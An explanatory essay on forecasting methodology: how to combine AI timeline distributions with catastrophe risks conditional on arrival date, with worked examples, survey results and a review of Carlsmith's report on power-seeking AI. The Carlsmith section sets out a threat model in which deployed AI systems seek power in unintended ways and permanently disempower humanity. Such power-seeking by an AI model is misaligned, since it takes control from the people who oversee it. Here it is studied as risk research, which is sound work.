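# Combining AI timeline distributions with catastrophe probabilities that depend on the arrival date

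## The two estimates and the rule that joins them

People who forecast the long-run effects of artificial intelligence tend to publish two kinds of estimate. One is a date, or a range of dates, for the arrival of AI powerful enough to transform the economy. The other is the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, nicknamed p(doom). Calculating a single overall probability of catastrophe requires knowing how to combine the two.

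The difficulty arises when the numbers come from different people. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave, on average, a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2033. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has put his p(doom) at around 20%. Should a reader multiply the two probabilities and conclude that the risk is 10%?

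Multiplying Musk's 20% by the 50% Metaculus probability that AGI arrives by 2033 usually doesn't give the overall probability of catastrophe. Musk's 20% may already allow for the chance that AGI comes late or never, in which case multiplying by 50% applies the same discount twice, which is double counting. If the 20% is instead the chance of catastrophe once AGI exists, the product is the probability that AGI arrives by 2033 and catastrophe follows. It leaves out any catastrophe that follows a later arrival. The risk may also differ between an arrival in 2030 and one in 2060, and Musk and the Metaculus users may not have the same event in mind.

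### What arrives, and what counts as catastrophe

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term goes back to Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which described a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or more significant. Karnofsky defined the term by the AI's effect and meant it to be more inclusive than terms such as AGI or superintelligence, but it still requires a very large effect. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that adopted the term, found that most newcomers misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" sounds so similar.

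AGI is defined by ability, but researchers haven't agreed on which abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) lists this definition with several others and criticizes all of them. Even the meaning of "transformative AI" varies. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the term for AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, which is stricter than Karnofsky's definition.

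These differences change the forecast dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Respondents who were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave a combined forecast of 50% by 2047, while those asked the same about every occupation gave 50% by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, and the survey team could not explain the gap of almost seventy years. Any calculation that uses a forecast date therefore needs to state how the event was defined.

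"Catastrophe" covers at least three outcomes. Extinction is the death of every human being. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. For mass death, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) sets the threshold at more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying within that period. Disempowerment is the hardest to define. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* asked attendees of a summit on existential risk in February 2026 for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median of 59 answers was 25%. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment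 if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it. The 25% figure therefore combines answers to somewhat different questions, from people whose choice of work already suggests that they take the risk seriously.

A catastrophe forecast often has an outcome deadline too, the date by which the disaster must happen to count. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) draws on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work to argue that a forecast needs an objective measure and a deadline. By that standard, "20%" is incomplete. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a more complete forecast when he put the chance of all humans dying "within the next decade" above 10%. A panel of AI forecasters that Harford also describes put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Hubinger's figure and the panel's cover different events and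 deadlines, so the gap between them doesn't cleanly measure how much they disagree.

### Conditional and overall probability

A conditional probability is the chance that one thing happens if another does. For example, a patient has a 50% chance of having an operation, and 4% of people who have that operation die during it. The patient's conditional risk of dying, given the operation, is 4%, and the overall risk of dying in the operation is 50% × 4% = 2%. It would be a mistake to halve the 2% because the operation may never take place, since the 2% already accounts for that.

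Let C be catastrophe and A the arrival of transformative AI. P(C | A) is the probability of catastrophe given that arrival, and it equals P(C and A) divided by P(A). P(C) is the overall probability of catastrophe, which many writers call unconditional. In a footnote, Growiec and Prettner make the same distinction between p(doom), which typically means extinction within this century, and p(doom|TAI), which means extinction following the arrival of transformative AI.

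The wording of a question often determines whether its answers are conditional or overall probabilities. The February 2026 survey asked about extinction or disempowerment before 2100, without adding "if AGI arrives" or restricting the cause to AI. Its 25% is therefore an overall probability that already includes the respondents' doubts about timing, and multiplying it by the chance of AGI would count those doubts twice.

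Some sources give both a conditional and an overall probability. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, reports a lecture by Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as fast as they can. His overall figure was lower, maybe 20%, for misaligned AI leaving people dead, enslaved or caught in the collateral damage within a year. The article's opening sentence confuses the two, giving the coin flip as the odds for the next year or so. Neither figure is a risk given arrival, because the first is conditional on the pace of development and the second is an overall probability.

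Older work mixes them as well. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) correctly splits the risk this century into how likely superintelligent AI is to be created and how likely a catastrophe is afterwards. But its summary table for the likelihood of catastrophe puts an expert survey's 18%, which is conditional on human-level AI existing, next to the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% for the 21st century, which is not.

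### The rule

The calculation has two inputs. The arrival distribution is one forecaster's set of probabilities for when transformative AI arrives, including the probability that it never does. The risk curve, r(t), is the probability that catastrophe ever follows, given that transformative AI arrives at time t. It has no outcome deadline, so a catastrophe thirty years after arrival counts as much as one in the first month.

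Growiec and Prettner work with the simplest case, a single period. Transformative AI arrives within it with probability p₁. AI then takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. After a takeover, doom follows if the AI's goals are misaligned from the start (p₃), or if they start out well aligned, go wrong later and resist correction (p₄). Their formula rearranges to

p(doom) = p₁ × [p₂p₃ + p₂(1 − p₃)p₄]

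and everything inside the square brackets is the risk conditional on arrival. With all four probabilities at 0.5, the bracket comes to 37.5% and the total to about 19%. Another of their illustrations makes arrival certain, with p₂ and p₃ at 0.3 and p₄ at 0.5. The bracket is then 19.5%, and so is the total. Two forecasters who both announce "about 20%" can therefore differ by a factor of nearly two over what happens once the technology exists.

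A single period cannot represent a risk that changes with the arrival date. For that the forecaster cuts the future into date brackets A₁, A₂, … Aₙ that do not overlap, and adds N for "never", so that exactly one of them will turn out true. The law of total probability, a basic theorem, then gives

P(C) = P(A₁)·P(C | A₁) + P(A₂)·P(C | A₂) + … + P(Aₙ)·P(C | Aₙ) + P(N)·P(C | N)

The overall probability is an average of the conditional risks, and each risk counts in proportion to how likely its bracket is.

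Narrower and narrower brackets turn the sum into an integral. Let f(t) be the density of the arrival distribution, so that the chance of arrival in a short interval of length dt around time t is f(t) dt. F(T), the area under f up to date T, is the probability of arrival by T. If catastrophe cannot happen without arrival, then

P(C) = ∫ r(t) f(t) dt

with the integral running from today into the indefinite future. The total area under f is the chance that transformative AI ever arrives, and it falls short of 1 for anyone who thinks it may never come.

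The integral omits the "never" term on the assumption that the probability of AI catastrophe is zero if transformative AI never arrives. Growiec and Prettner state outright that there is no existential risk from AI in that case. For extinction or mass death, the assumption looks roughly right, at least in the short run. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to suppose slow AI progress, with AI still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. The median expert gave a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by that year, compared with 1% under rapid progress. The same experts' slow-progress figure for 2100 was 2%, but it doesn't measure the risk without arrival, because transformative AI could still arrive in the seventy years after 2030.

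The assumption fails when the bar for catastrophe is low. *New paper: Prioritizing Risks from AI* reports a study of 272 experts that set the bar at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale. For 18 of 24 areas of risk, the experts put the chance of such an outcome within five years above 10%, and these estimates were not conditional on arrival. Ordinary AI could clearly do damage on that scale.

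An analyst who does not assume that the probability of AI catastrophe is zero if transformative AI never arrives can call that probability q and add q × P(never) to the integral. hadad (2026), in the forum post *P(doom | no AGI) > 0*, imagines a world that halts AI development and then dies of "mirror life", synthetic organisms that researchers learn to make over the following decades, with existing AI models having sped up the work a little. This case counts toward q only if the catastrophe would not have happened without the models. A future in which weaker AI causes a disaster that prevents transformative AI from ever being built also belongs under "never".

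For the same reason, a published arrival distribution may need adjusting before use. Grace and colleagues told respondents to the "every task" question to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. The resulting curve, which gives 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, is itself conditional and leaves out futures in which a war or pandemic stops the research.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A forecaster gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, a 40% chance of arriving from 2036 to 2050, a 20% chance of arriving after 2050, and a 10% chance of never arriving. The forecaster also thinks later arrival is safer.

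| Arrival | Probability of arrival | Risk given arrival then | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2035 | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| 2036–2050 | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| After 2050 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Never | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 22% |

The overall probability of AI catastrophe is 22%. More than half comes from the earliest bracket, although the forecaster thinks arrival by 2035 is unlikely. Someone who multiplied only the first row, as the reader of the Metaculus and Musk figures was tempted to do, would get 12% and miss the other 10 percentage points. Replacing the zero in the "never" row with 2% would add 10% × 2% = 0.2 points, far less than the uncertainty in any other row.

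Of 1,000 equally likely futures, transformative AI arrives in 900, and catastrophe occurs in 220 of those and in none of the other 100. The risk conditional on arrival at some date is therefore 220 out of 900, or about 24.4%, and multiplying that by the 90% chance of arrival gives the overall 22%. A plain average of the three risks, 40%, 20% and 10%, would give 23.3%, which is wrong because it treats the three brackets as equally likely. The conditional and overall figures are close only because the forecaster is so confident that transformative AI will arrive. If the chance of arrival were 45%, with the same proportions between the brackets, the conditional risk would still be about 24%, but the overall probability of catastrophe would be 11%.

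The forecaster first defines arrival and catastrophe, then divides 100% among the date brackets and "never". For each bracket, the forecaster estimates the risk of catastrophe if transformative AI arrives then. The forecaster then multiplies each bracket's probability by its risk and adds up the products, including the "never" term if it is large enough to matter. Before borrowing anyone else's figure, the forecaster needs to find out what it is conditional on. As years pass without an arrival, or as new evidence changes either estimate, the forecaster revises the entries and recalculates the sum.

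## What a “by 2070” question asks

Many published forecasts of AI risk include a date, and in several of the best-known ones it is 2070. In "If AGI arrives by 2070, what is the probability that it leads to catastrophe?", the date is part of the condition. It limits when AGI arrives but not when the catastrophe happens. In "What is the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070?", the date is a deadline for the catastrophe, and there is no condition. Some questions use 2070 in both ways, so the technology has to arrive and the catastrophe has to follow by that date.

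Moving the outcome deadline from 2070 to 2100 can only raise the probability, because every catastrophe that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. But the probability can rise or fall if the arrival date in the condition is moved later, because this adds later arrivals, which may be more or less dangerous than the earlier ones.

### Averaging over the arrival dates

Suppose a question has a date only in the condition, "given that transformative AI arrives by T". The answer is a date-bounded conditional: the probability that transformative AI arrives by T and catastrophe follows, divided by F(T). The top of that fraction is the integral for the overall probability, stopped at T:

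P(C | arrival by T) = ∫ r(t) f(t) dt ÷ F(T)

with the integral running from today to T. Dividing by F(T) rescales the part of the arrival distribution before T so that it adds up to 100%. The date-bounded conditional is therefore an average of the risk curve over the arrivals before T, with each arrival date weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks it is.

The forecaster in the earlier worked example gave a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2035, with a risk of 40%, and a 40% chance of arrival from 2036 to 2050, with a risk of 20%. For arrival by 2050, the numerator is 12% + 8% = 20% and F(2050) is 70%, so the date-bounded conditional is about 28.6%. It is 40% for arrival by 2035 and 24.4% for arrival at any date. It falls as T gets later because this forecaster thinks later arrivals are safer. A forecaster who assigned the same risk to every arrival date would give the same answer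 for every T.

A date-bounded conditional also depends on its author's timeline. Suppose a second forecaster accepts every risk in the example and the 70% chance of arrival by 2050, but splits that 70% into 10% by 2035 and 60% from 2036 to 2050. This forecaster's probability of catastrophe given arrival by 2050 is (4% + 12%) ÷ 70%, or about 22.9%. The two forecasters disagree only about when before 2050 the technology will arrive, but their answers differ by almost six percentage points.

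Respondents can also easily misread "by 2070" as "in 2070". Someone who pictures AGI arriving in 2070 will report r(2070), the risk at the end of the period, instead of the average risk over all the years up to 2070.

### Adding a deadline for the catastrophe

Since r(t) has no outcome deadline, a forecaster answering a question that sets one also needs a view about the lag, the time between arrival and catastrophe. Let G(s) be the probability that the lag is at most s years, in the futures where catastrophe does follow. If transformative AI arrives at t and the deadline is D, there are D − t years left, and the chance of a catastrophe in time is

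r(t) × G(D − t)

The simplest choice for G is an exponential lag, which has a half-life, like radioactive decay. With a median lag of ten years, half of the catastrophes come within ten years of arrival, three quarters within twenty and seven eighths within thirty. For a median of m years, the formula is G(s) = 1 − 2^(−s/m).

Suppose the risk is 40%, transformative AI arrives in 2060, the deadline is 2070 and the median lag is ten years. Half of the catastrophes happen in time, so the answer is 20%. The other half happen after 2070, and the question treats those futures as if nothing had gone wrong. Keeping the risk at 40% and changing only the arrival date gives these results:

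| Arrival | Years left before 2070 | Share of catastrophes in time | Chance of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 40 | 94% | 37.5% |
| 2050 | 20 | 75% | 30% |
| 2060 | 10 | 50% | 20% |
| 2068 | 2 | 13% | 5% |

This forecaster thinks arrival in 2068 is exactly as dangerous as arrival in 2030. A reader who saw only the last column and didn't know about the deadline would conclude that late arrival is about seven times safer.

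With a date in the condition as well as a deadline, the two formulas combine. If T is no later than D,

P(C by D | arrival by T) = ∫ r(t) G(D − t) f(t) dt ÷ F(T)

again integrating from today to T. Suppose that arrival is equally likely in every year from 2030 to 2070 and cannot come earlier, and that the risk is always 40%. With both dates at 2070, about 66% of the catastrophes arrive in time and the answer is about 26%. If the outcome deadline moves to 2100 and the condition stays at 2070, the answer rises to about 38%, close to the full 40%.

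How much a deadline matters depends on the kind of catastrophe. A 2070 deadline excludes very little of the risk if AI systems take over within months of becoming able to, but it could exclude most of the risk if people lose control gradually over several decades. The exponential lag fits gradual loss of control poorly, because it makes catastrophe most likely right after arrival. A forecaster who expects a slow start needs a different G.

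### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at Open Philanthropy, gives the best-known estimate with both dates set to 2070. It examines one route to existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. On this route, people build capable AI systems with flawed objectives, and the systems gain power over humans in ways nobody intended.

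The report is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, using models of the world accurate enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith splits the argument into six premises, all under the heading "By 2070", and gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

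| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
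| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases of AI seeking power that don't fit all six premises. Low and high estimates for the premises give totals from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's own central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations come to mind.

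The 5% is the overall probability of catastrophe by 2070, and it accounts for a 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems by then. Dividing the product of the premises by the first premise (5.1% ÷ 65%) gives a risk of about 7.9% if APS systems are feasible by 2070. An appendix to the report repeats the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, whose product is 4.6%. Dividing that by 65% gives 7%. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because Carlsmith tried to keep the two versions consistent.

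The resulting figure of about 8% is a conditional probability, but it is not the average of r(t). A future in which APS systems become feasible in 2068 counts toward the 8% only if, within about two years, developers build and deploy the systems, the systems do a trillion dollars of damage, and humanity permanently loses control. If the same events take until 2075, the future counts as one without a catastrophe. Carlsmith notes that the numbers are specific to 2070 and would be higher for a later date, or if one assumed that sufficiently advanced systems are developed. He chose 2070 to remind readers that they or their children can expect to live to see how things turn out. The argument doesn't require the systems to arrive in any particular period.

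Carlsmith gives no lag between arrival and catastrophe, so nobody can work out exactly how much risk the deadline leaves out. If arrivals are spread evenly from 2030 to 2070 and the risk is the same for every arrival date, a 7.9% risk by 2070 would correspond to an eventual risk of roughly 8.5% with a median lag of two years, 12% with ten years and 17% with twenty.

The definition of arrival matters here too. Premise 1 is about when people could afford to build APS systems, which may be well before anyone builds them or the economy changes. Carlsmith also deliberately chose a low threshold for "advanced", so it includes some systems that might not be very threatening. Counting arrival only where there are also strong incentives to build the systems would mean dividing by 52%, which gives 9.9%. None of these figures is the risk given transformative AI, although a reader could easily mistake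 any of them for it.

### Reviews and revisions of the estimate

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, answered the same six questions with 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%. The product is 30%, six times Carlsmith's. Both gave 65% for feasibility, so the whole gap comes from the other five premises. Given feasibility, the probability of catastrophe is 46% for Lifland and 8% for Carlsmith. Lifland put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI, including those outside the six premises, at 35–40%.

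Lifland's main objection was that the premises encourage readers to picture one dangerous system, or one group of them, and ask whether it will succeed. Lifland thought it more natural to ask how humanity could reach a state in which no developer deploys such a system, which may be hard when there are many developers. Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters but thought that a broader focus on good outcomes would bring in too many other questions. The objection also applies to deadlines, because with a 2070 deadline, a world counts as a success if it reaches that year unharmed, even if any careless company could still cause a disaster.

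Dividing out the first premise can also change whose estimate is higher. Another reviewer, the philosopher David Wallace, gave an overall figure of about 2%, less than half of Carlsmith's. It is lower only because Wallace thought APS systems had just a 10% chance of becoming feasible by 2070. Given feasibility, Wallace's estimate of the risk is around 20%, more than double Carlsmith's 8%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report raising the overall estimate to above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the individual premises, but a change in premise 1 cannot explain the increase by itself. Even if APS systems were certain to become feasible by 2070, the original figures for the other five premises would give only 7.9%. So at least one of those five, or the allowance for other scenarios, must have gone up. Shorter timelines could still be part of the reason, because earlier feasibility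 leaves more time before 2070 for the remaining steps.

A group of superforecasters, people with a measured record of very accurate forecasts on mostly short-range questions, later answered the same questions for the forecasting company Good Judgment. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) reports that the group put feasibility by 2070 at 80%, higher than Carlsmith had, but the overall risk by 2070 at only 1%. Dividing 1% by 80% gives a risk by 2070 of about 1.3%, given feasibility by then. The group also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, given AGI by 2070.

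The deadline is 130 years later, which should raise the figure. The condition also differs. The group gave AGI by 2070 a 40% probability, half what it gave APS systems, so AGI was probably a more demanding standard and perhaps a more dangerous technology. These answers don't show how much of the difference between 1.3% and 6% comes from each change.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put questions about AI risk to a larger group of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. Participants first made their own forecasts and then revised them in teams over four stages, writing down their reasons as they went. The organisers offered prizes for good explanations because they wanted to see whether people could persuade each other. One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's post about the superforecasters,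 said their group barely argued.

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 until that year, so for questions about years after 2030, the institute also asked participants to predict the answers of other superforecasters and experts, and rewarded accurate predictions. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the best scorers tended to give lower estimates of risk. This is weak evidence for the lower estimates, because superforecasters are a small group who have often discussed forecasts with one another, and their advantage came from predicting each other's answers.

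The tournament asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 0.0001%, 0.03% and 0.38%, and the AI experts' were 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%. These are overall probabilities, so they rise with later deadlines both because the technology has more time to arrive and because a catastrophe has more time to follow. A reader cannot separate these two effects without a conditional question.

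The tournament had no conditional questions about extinction caused by AI, but a follow-up survey asked about it on the assumption that AGI had arisen by 2070. The survey defined AGI as any scenario in which cheap AI systems can fully replace human labour, or bring about a comparably deep transformation. According to Hadshar's companion post on timelines, the survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, and participants had no reward for accuracy and no teams to discuss the questions with. Only some tournament participants responded, so the medians below, including those from the tournament, cover only those respondents.

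| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament: AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Follow-up: human extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Follow-up: human extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their forecast of AI extinction by 2100 when they assume AGI by 2070, but the two questions compared were about different events. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, and the superforecasters' median was 0.225%. The follow-up, which assumed AGI by 2070, asked for "the probability of human extinction" without naming a cause, and their median was 1%. A literal reader of the follow-up would have included nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid. The experts' median tripled between the same two questions. Hadshar quotes both wordings and describes the definitions of extinction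 as slightly different, but leaving out the cause is a large difference when the probabilities are this small.

The tournament had also asked about extinction from any cause by 2100 without assuming AGI, which allows a like-for-like comparison. The superforecasters' median was 1%, the same as they later gave assuming AGI by 2070. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives 6% for domain experts, the same as the AI experts' later figure. On this comparison, neither group's forecast rises when AGI by 2070 is assumed. The comparison is imperfect because the tournament medians cover participants in general, while the follow-up medians cover only those who responded to it.

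Superforecasters very likely thought AGI would affect the risk of extinction, since they had rated AI as a more likely cause of extinction by 2100 than nuclear war or natural disasters. Many probably took a question about AGI to be about extinction caused by AI, in which case their forecasts may well have gone up a lot. Others may have read it literally. The median could mix both readings, so the claim that superforecasters quadrupled their forecast is possible but unproven.

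The two sets of answers also come from different dates. Participants stopped updating their tournament forecasts on 31 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, during the follow-up. Some participants may have changed their minds about AI between the two sets of answers, regardless of what they were asked to assume.

The two follow-up questions allow a cleaner comparison because both assumed AGI by 2070 and asked about human extinction, and only the outcome deadline moved, from 2100 to 2200. The superforecasters' median tripled, from 1% to 3%, while the experts' median rose only from 6% to 7%. Taken at face value, superforecasters placed two thirds of the extinction risk through 2200 after 2100, and experts placed one seventh of it there. The experts' median was six times the superforecasters' with the earlier deadline and a little over twice as high with the later one.

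One explanation is that superforecasters expected a much longer lag between AGI and an AI catastrophe. Another is that the question's wording let them include a constant background risk of extinction from nuclear war or a pandemic, which involves no such lag. If AGI arrives in 2060 and the risk of extinction then stays the same every year, the total risk over 140 years is about three and a half times the total over 40 years, which is close to the superforecasters' threefold rise. Because the survey didn't specify a cause of extinction, it can't show which explanation is right.

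A later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, also found that the deadline affects how far people seem to disagree. Its participants were 22 experts and forecasters, some concerned about AI and some sceptical. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The disagreement shrank when the groups considered longer periods, so part of the gap for 2100 was about when a catastrophe would happen.

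The follow-up to the tournament also repeated its questions assuming "transformative AI" by 2070 instead of AGI. It defined transformative AI as world economic output in some year being more than 15% above the highest level in any earlier year. The superforecasters' medians stayed at 1% for 2100 and 3% for 2200. The experts' medians fell from 6% to 3% for 2100 and from 7% to 5% for 2200. Changing the condition moved the experts' medians by 2 to 3 percentage points, while extending the deadline by a century moved them by 1 to 2.

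The respondents thought both conditions unlikely. The median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13% for superforecasters and 20% for AI experts, and for the growth-based definition it was 3.8% and 15%. Those forecasts are now four years old and look low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-range questions from the tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts had done about equally well, and both had underestimated progress in AI. A forecaster who now expects AGI much sooner than 2070 can't keep the 1% and replace only the 13%, because earlier arrival leaves more time for a catastrophe before 2100, and the risk at each arrival date may be different too.

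### What the question has to state

A forecaster who writes a question of this kind, or borrows an answer to one, should be able to find each of the following in the wording:

1. What counts as arrival. The dates on which a system becomes affordable to build, on which somebody builds it and on which it transforms the economy could be years apart.
2. Which arrival dates to assume, if any. "In 2070" means a single year, and "by 2070" means an average over all the years up to then. The question should also give a day, because Carlsmith uses both "by 2070" and "before 2070", and for systems that become feasible in 2068 an extra year makes a real difference.
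3. What counts as catastrophe, with a threshold where possible, such as a population below 5,000.
4. Whether AI has to be the cause.
5. The outcome deadline, or a statement that there isn't one.

The follow-up question could then read: "Suppose that cheap AI systems first become able to replace all human labour at some time before 1 January 2070. What is the probability that AI causes the human population to fall below 5,000 before 1 January 2200?" To measure how much the assumption matters, the survey should also ask the same people this question without its first sentence, at the same time. To measure r(t), the survey should name a single year of arrival in the first sentence and replace "before 1 January 2200" with "ever".

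## Asking for the risk at each arrival date

A question about a single arrival year gives one point on the risk curve, so getting the rest means asking the same forecaster about several arrival dates. The calculation is the same as in the worked example, but the order of the questions matters. The forecaster first fixes the definitions, then gives the arrival distribution, including the probability of "never". Only then does the forecaster divide the future into brackets and give a risk for each. After adding up the products of probability and risk, the forecaster looks at the total and can change any of the answers.

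Skipping the definitions can shift the whole curve. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a set of small polls on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, asked for the mildest outcome people would still call doom. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment. One commenter put the chance of disempowerment without mass death at 60%, far above their figure for a violent catastrophe. Their answer for every bracket would depend mainly on which outcomes the question included.

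The question about each bracket also needs careful wording, because a forecaster can picture a late arrival in two ways. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 could imagine agreeing with people who think it will take decades, or could keep the same beliefs and ask what must have happened to delay it. A conditional probability requires the second approach. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with short timelines, drew this distinction in 2022. If he had held the longer timelines of the researcher Ajeya Cotra, his overall probability of catastrophe would have been below 50%. But when he kept his own timelines and supposed that AGI arrived in 2042, he also had to consider stranger futures, such as one where a frightening accident in 2025 leads to a 15-year ban that ends when North Korea builds AGI. He thought those futures were more dangerous, and gave a higher risk for late arrival than he had expected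 to.

### The extension method

Statisticians use a similar procedure for other subjects. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is a set of methods for turning expert judgement into probability distributions. In its "extension" method, experts first settle on a distribution for one unknown quantity, then judge a second quantity at several values of the first. Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest*, recommend it where experts see a natural causal link from the first quantity to the second. It is particularly useful if knowing the first would make the second easier to judge. The method therefore suits a forecaster who thinks the risk depends on when transformative AI arrives.

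Holzhauer and colleagues tried this method at the drug company Novartis, where five experts met for four hours to predict how well an asthma drug would do in large trials. An earlier trial had measured the drug's effect on a type of white blood cell but not on asthma attacks, which mattered more. The statisticians already had a distribution for the effect on the cell count, with a median reduction of 66%. They rounded this to 65%, because experts find round numbers easier to think about, and asked how far attacks would fall if the cell count fell by that much. The group agreed on a distribution with a median of about 33%. The experts then gave median attack reductions for cell reductions of 50%, 75%, 60% and 70%, in that order. A simulation combined these answers with the cell count distribution to produce one distribution for the drug's effect on attacks. The predictions agreed well with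 the later trial results, but this is only weak evidence for the method because it comes from one drug.

For AI, the arrival date takes the place of the cell count, and catastrophe takes the place of the attacks. Because catastrophe either happens or doesn't, the forecaster gives one probability for each arrival date instead of a whole distribution, and the simulation reduces to a weighted average. The case where AI never arrives needs a separate question because it has no arrival date.

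Suppose a forecaster thinks that, if transformative AI arrives at all, there is a 5% chance that it comes by 2028, 25% by 2033, 50% by 2041, 75% by 2050 and 95% by 2080. Under the extension method, the forecaster would first give the risk for arrival in about 2040, then for 2028 and 2080, and finally for 2033 and 2050.

The order matters because people anchor on the first number they see and adjust too little from it. Anthony O'Hagan, one of SHELF's developers, demonstrates this in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019). He asked people on training courses about the number of Muslims the 2011 census had counted in England and Wales. Some first gave the probability that the number was above 8 million, and others the probability that it was above 2 million. Then each group answered the other question. Those who started with 8 million gave higher probabilities, on average, for both questions.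 Similarly, a forecaster who starts with the earliest and most dangerous bracket and works forward could keep each answer too close to the last, which would make the risk curve too flat.

SHELF also offers a way to elicit the arrival distribution. The forecaster gives a plausible range, then the median, and then the values that divide the range into equally likely thirds or quarters. Ready-made brackets, by contrast, distort the answers because people tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they see. O'Hagan asked another group to predict China's medal total at the next summer Olympics. People who saw a single category for "less than 60" gave it 7.7% on average, while those who saw it split in two gave the parts 10.4% in total. The sample was small, but the effect is well known from earlier research. A questionnaire with four brackets before 2040 and one after it would therefore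 probably make early arrival look likelier than the forecaster believes. It is safer to ask for dates first and choose the brackets afterwards.

Forecasters also find it hard to quantify the tails of a distribution. When O'Hagan asked people for an upper limit on the length of a taxi journey, they gave about 90 minutes whether they were asked for a limit they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost sure" of. So a forecaster's "5% by 2028" may mean little more than "unlikely". That figure is worth checking if the risk curve is highest at early dates, where a few percentage points of probability can add noticeably to the total risk.

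### Wide and narrow brackets

Wider brackets require fewer questions, but the forecaster has to average the risk over all the dates in each bracket. Suppose the probability of arrival in 2036–2050 is 40%, and the risk falls steadily from 30% at the start of the bracket to 10% at the end. A forecaster who pictures the middle of the bracket will say 20%, which contributes 8 percentage points to the total. This is correct if every date in the bracket is equally likely. If three quarters of the bracket's probability falls in the first five years, the average risk is about 24%, and the bracket should contribute 9.7 points.

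If a bracket has probability w and the risk within it ranges from r₁ to r₂, its contribution must lie between w × r₁ and w × r₂, which in the example is between 4 and 12 points. Using a single risk from that range for the whole bracket therefore gives an error of at most w × (r₂ − r₁). The bracket is worth splitting when this is larger than the forecaster would accept. A bracket with a probability of 1% is hardly ever worth splitting, however steep the curve is there.

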